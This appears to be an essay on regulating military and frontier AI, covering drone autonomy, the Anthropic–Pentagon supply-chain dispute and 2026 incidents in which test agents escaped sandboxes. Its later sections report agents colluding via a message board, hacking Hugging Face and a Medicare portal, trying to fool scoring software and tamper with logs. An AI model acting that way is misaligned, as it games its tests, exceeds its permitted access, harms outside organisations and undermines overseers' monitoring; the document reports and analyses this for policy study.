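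Human approval depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. For many drones in Ukraine, the operator therefore chooses a target and software controls the last part of the flight. If jamming begins before the operator has chosen, the army either loses the drone or lets the software choose the target. An army that obeyed a rule requiring human approval would lose more drones than an enemy that ignored it.

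The ICRC's proposal would be easier to obey in one respect, because it would allow some autonomous attacks on objects such as radars and missiles, where an army gains most from speed. It would forbid autonomous attacks that target people. But soldiers are among the most common targets in war, so this ban would restrict armies far more than the laser ban did.

Scharre and Lamberth also think that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. That fear works when both sides would rather go without a weapon. If each army expects to gain from autonomous drones even when its enemy has them too, fear of retaliation won't stop either army from using them.

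### A supplier's limits on an army

If governments won't limit themselves, a company that sells them AI could try to limit them by contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), which began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

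Anthropic told the court that it had agreed to drop every restriction on the department's use of Claude except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. DW reported that Amodei argued mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and AI was not yet reliable enough to run deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control. In its public statement in February, Anthropic accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions.

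The department wanted to be free to use Claude for anything lawful. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore about who should have the final say over future uses.

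The department's concern was reasonable because a commander can't stop during a battle to ask whether a supplier approves. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. In a second statement, Anthropic replied that its two limits concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no role in operational decisions.

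The government did much more than look for another supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Officials normally reserve the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The government had also threatened to use a Cold War law to force Anthropic to comply.

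As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, Hegseth made two designations under different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one because the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

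The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. They decided that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would make it refuse military work the department considered authorised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery. The court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could supply updates.

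The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

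The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic forbids. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 20 November that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His account conflicts with the two limits in Anthropic's petition. He may have meant the standard terms for defence contractors, since he was talking partly about the department's suppliers.

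The dispute shows that a supplier can withhold its own product but can't impose a rule on the state. The department can buy models from Anthropic's competitors, and CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic did have some bargaining power, since the military depended on its models. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used them in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. But that dependence was also one of the department's reasons for wanting control.

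A contractual limit is hard to enforce because a supplier may never learn how an army uses a model on a secret network. Training the model to refuse prohibited uses is more effective because it doesn't depend on reports from the customer. Under the September ruling, however, such refusals give the department a legal reason to exclude the supplier.

Congress is better placed than any supplier to restrict military uses of AI. If contracts allow any lawful use, a law that forbids a use also removes it from all of those contracts. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June to preserve human accountability in military AI, but Congress hasn't passed it.

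### What an observer could see

Even a clear rule on human control would be hard to verify, because the evidence lies in software and records that armies keep secret. The rule would fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to detect violations would also reveal too much about a country's military.

Observers disagree about whether armies use fully autonomous weapons. Experts told the news agency DPA that there was no evidence of it yet, according to IBTimes UK, while activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that in a few places armies have deployed drones that can strike independently. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a captured Russian drone carried a commercial AI computer and could search for targets by itself. Such wreckage is evidence of what a drone could do, but an operator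 might still have chosen the target in any particular attack.

A record of human approval may not mean much either. If software proposes 240 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, the officer has two minutes for each. With 2,400 targets, the officer is still involved in every decision but has only 12 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but not to check the evidence. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on targets suggested by an AI system in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts examine each target independently, and outsiders couldn't inspect the records to find out who was right.

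In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every strike, including the operator's decision, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record. If another state accused an army of an unlawful attack, investigators could open the record of that strike and check it against the fingerprint, and the army would reveal nothing about its other operations. This could expose later tampering, but it couldn't show that the record was true when the army made it, or that the operator had thought about the decision.

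Some limits would be easier to check because they concern hardware. A missile that can detect only radar signals can't detect people, and a drone without a radio receiver can't receive anyone's approval after launch. Inspectors could examine the hardware on a captured weapon, or on a sample that its owner agreed to show them. But these limits govern what an army builds, so governments that wanted to make a limit on military use easier to verify would have to add limits on the weapons themselves.

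## Whether harm can come before anyone uses the model

Rules on military AI mostly concern systems that an army has already put into service. A frontier model can cause damage earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it, and this is the basis of the strongest objection to use rules, which is that they act too late. The argument has three steps:

1. A model can cause damage during training, testing or internal deployment.
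2. Use rules take effect at release, or apply only to outside users.
3. Use rules therefore miss this damage.

The evidence that unreleased models are dangerous was thin until the incidents of 2026. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that a developer may learn that a model is dangerous only after building it, when thieves could already copy it. Its example is LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked in 2023. But Meta had already shared the weights with approved researchers, so the leak shows how an access rule can fail rather than how harm can precede release.

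### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a research model the company never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

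The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. They found a way to communicate through a message board and reach the internet, and starting on 11 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had an answer the test would accept, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had found the answer.

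*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents spent days trying to fool the scoring software and tried to tamper with logs.

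Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents obtained some of its private data and credentials for several of its systems, but OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. The law that most obviously applied was the American ban on entering computers without authorisation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

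OpenAI didn't connect its models to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Yet an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

### Anthropic's tests and the Australian portal

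The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest case dated from April. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the test environment, which the company ran with an outside firm called Irregular, was misconfigured and left them connected.

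One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside computers ran it. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. That description is fair for the model that believed it was in a simulation, but less convincing for the model that reached the database, which carried on in all four of its runs after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. The American law on unauthorised access is again the obvious rule to apply, but the two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they would have had nothing to report to the police.

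In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, as part of an evaluation that was not a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June, after failing to get unpublished data from a health research agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public files from Services Australia, which runs the portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

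The company had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't notify the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. It emailed the notice to an inbox that collects security tips from the public.

Accounts of the law conflict. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, whereas HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. They probably differ because the basic offence requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended it. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

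These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before release, but the harm so far has been modest. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications of the Medicare breach as minor. Whether an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe is still a matter of prediction.

### Using a model to build its successor

Internal deployment can also cause harm indirectly, by speeding up the development race. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

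The 26% figure needs caution because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It is also a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A share of 50% would make research 2 times as fast, and a share of 90% would make it 10 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because experiments still have to wait for chips and people have to check results, or larger if Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

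A company can use a new model for research months before it sells access to it, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. If the law postpones only the release, the company loses some sales but can still use the new model to build the next one. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same, and to skip checks that would delay their internal use.

Using a model internally could also pass its faults on to later models. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and that training had reinforced the cheating. If a model that cheats helped write the tests for its successor, those tests might be easy to cheat on. Nobody has reported such a case, but a rule on how customers use the finished product would not prevent one.

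### What the law leaves out

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Developers must still obey other EU law, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent's escape from a simulated environment hardly fits that definition.

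Using a finished system inside the company can count as putting it into service, which would end the exemption for that system. The duties for general-purpose models are less certain to apply. According to the Act's Recital 97, they do not cover a developer's own model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether writing the code for the next commercial model is "essential" in this sense.

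LawAI notes that some writers think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though regulators can't enforce the rules until it launches. Even on that reading, a research model that its developer never plans to release could escape the Act.

The laws also differ on which incidents a developer must report.

| Law | What it requires developers to report | Does it cover the Hugging Face intrusion? |
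|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage); deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless the agents' deception qualifies |
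| Australia's planned standards | Cybersecurity incidents, "rapidly" | Probably, depending on the final text |

The European dispute is partly about the word "property". Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for products, where property seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model". LawAI argues that this includes attacks by a model, because one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies out its own weights. That reading fits the purpose of the duty, but the guidelines don't bind courts or companies.

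OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the Commission's AI Office. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released on 9 July, was also involved, and LawAI considers this a more natural reason for the report than the internal model's involvement. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the intrusion. The company did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

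In California, a developer may also have to decide whether the model used enough training compute to be a "frontier model". LawAI would extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones, and require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself. The company would then report events it can observe instead of having to judge catastrophic risk. An executive order already directs state officials to recommend a broader definition.

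### Whether use rules can reach the developer

Supporters of use rules can reply that the argument defines such rules too narrowly. A use rule can cover a developer's own acts, such as testing a model or writing code with it. Laws against computer misuse have no exception for AI developers.

In the United States, the difficulty is intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that a company could be liable if it switches off safeguards and leaves a capable model with a route to outside networks. They rely on a provision about people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program had copied itself across university and military networks without further direction from him.

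Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant to confine their models, which weakens the comparison. The provision covers damage caused recklessly, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company intended the entry. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system breaks in. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the existing law and Congress to extend it to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

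A civil claim for negligence would not require intent, but the victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Liability for accidents in internal tests therefore depends heavily on developers reporting them.

Legislators could instead regulate testing as a use, requiring anyone who tests a highly capable agent to isolate it, monitor it, and stop it if it leaves its assigned task. This rule would apply to Anthropic, and also to testers that a rule covering only frontier developers would miss, such as Irregular or a university testing an open-weight model.

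OpenAI's findings suggest that this could work without a cap on capability. In later tests, ChatGPT's instructions and software controls reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. These estimates may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made them. The law would have to focus on isolation and monitoring. It could not require every test to include the safeguards that customers' versions have, because developers need to know what a model can do without them.

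Only a developer and its contractors can normally run an unreleased model. A rule on testing one therefore applies to a handful of companies, obliges them to take precautions before any harm occurs, and requires inspectors to look inside the firm. Such a rule imposes a duty on developers, even if it is written as a rule on use. The reply is right that lawmakers can address harm before release, but they can't do so by regulating customers and leaving developers alone. Koonin, who already wants to require confidential records from developers, can accept this more easily than Ng can.

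Australia is moving the same way. Its government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies, and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes a requirement to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes a possible new offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Like a ban on fraud, the offence would apply only after harm had occurred, but it would punish the developer for inadequate precautions rather than for an intentional intrusion. Parliament has not yet passed any of these proposals.

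Research automation is harder to fit into a use rule. A law could require a company to keep records when a model helps build its successor and to have people review the model's work, which would be another developer duty. But a temporary ban on that use, such as Amodei's waiting period, would be a development limit because it would slow the building of more capable AI. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's agents first got around their restrictions during training runs in May and June, so a rule on what those agents could do would also have been a rule on how OpenAI trained them.
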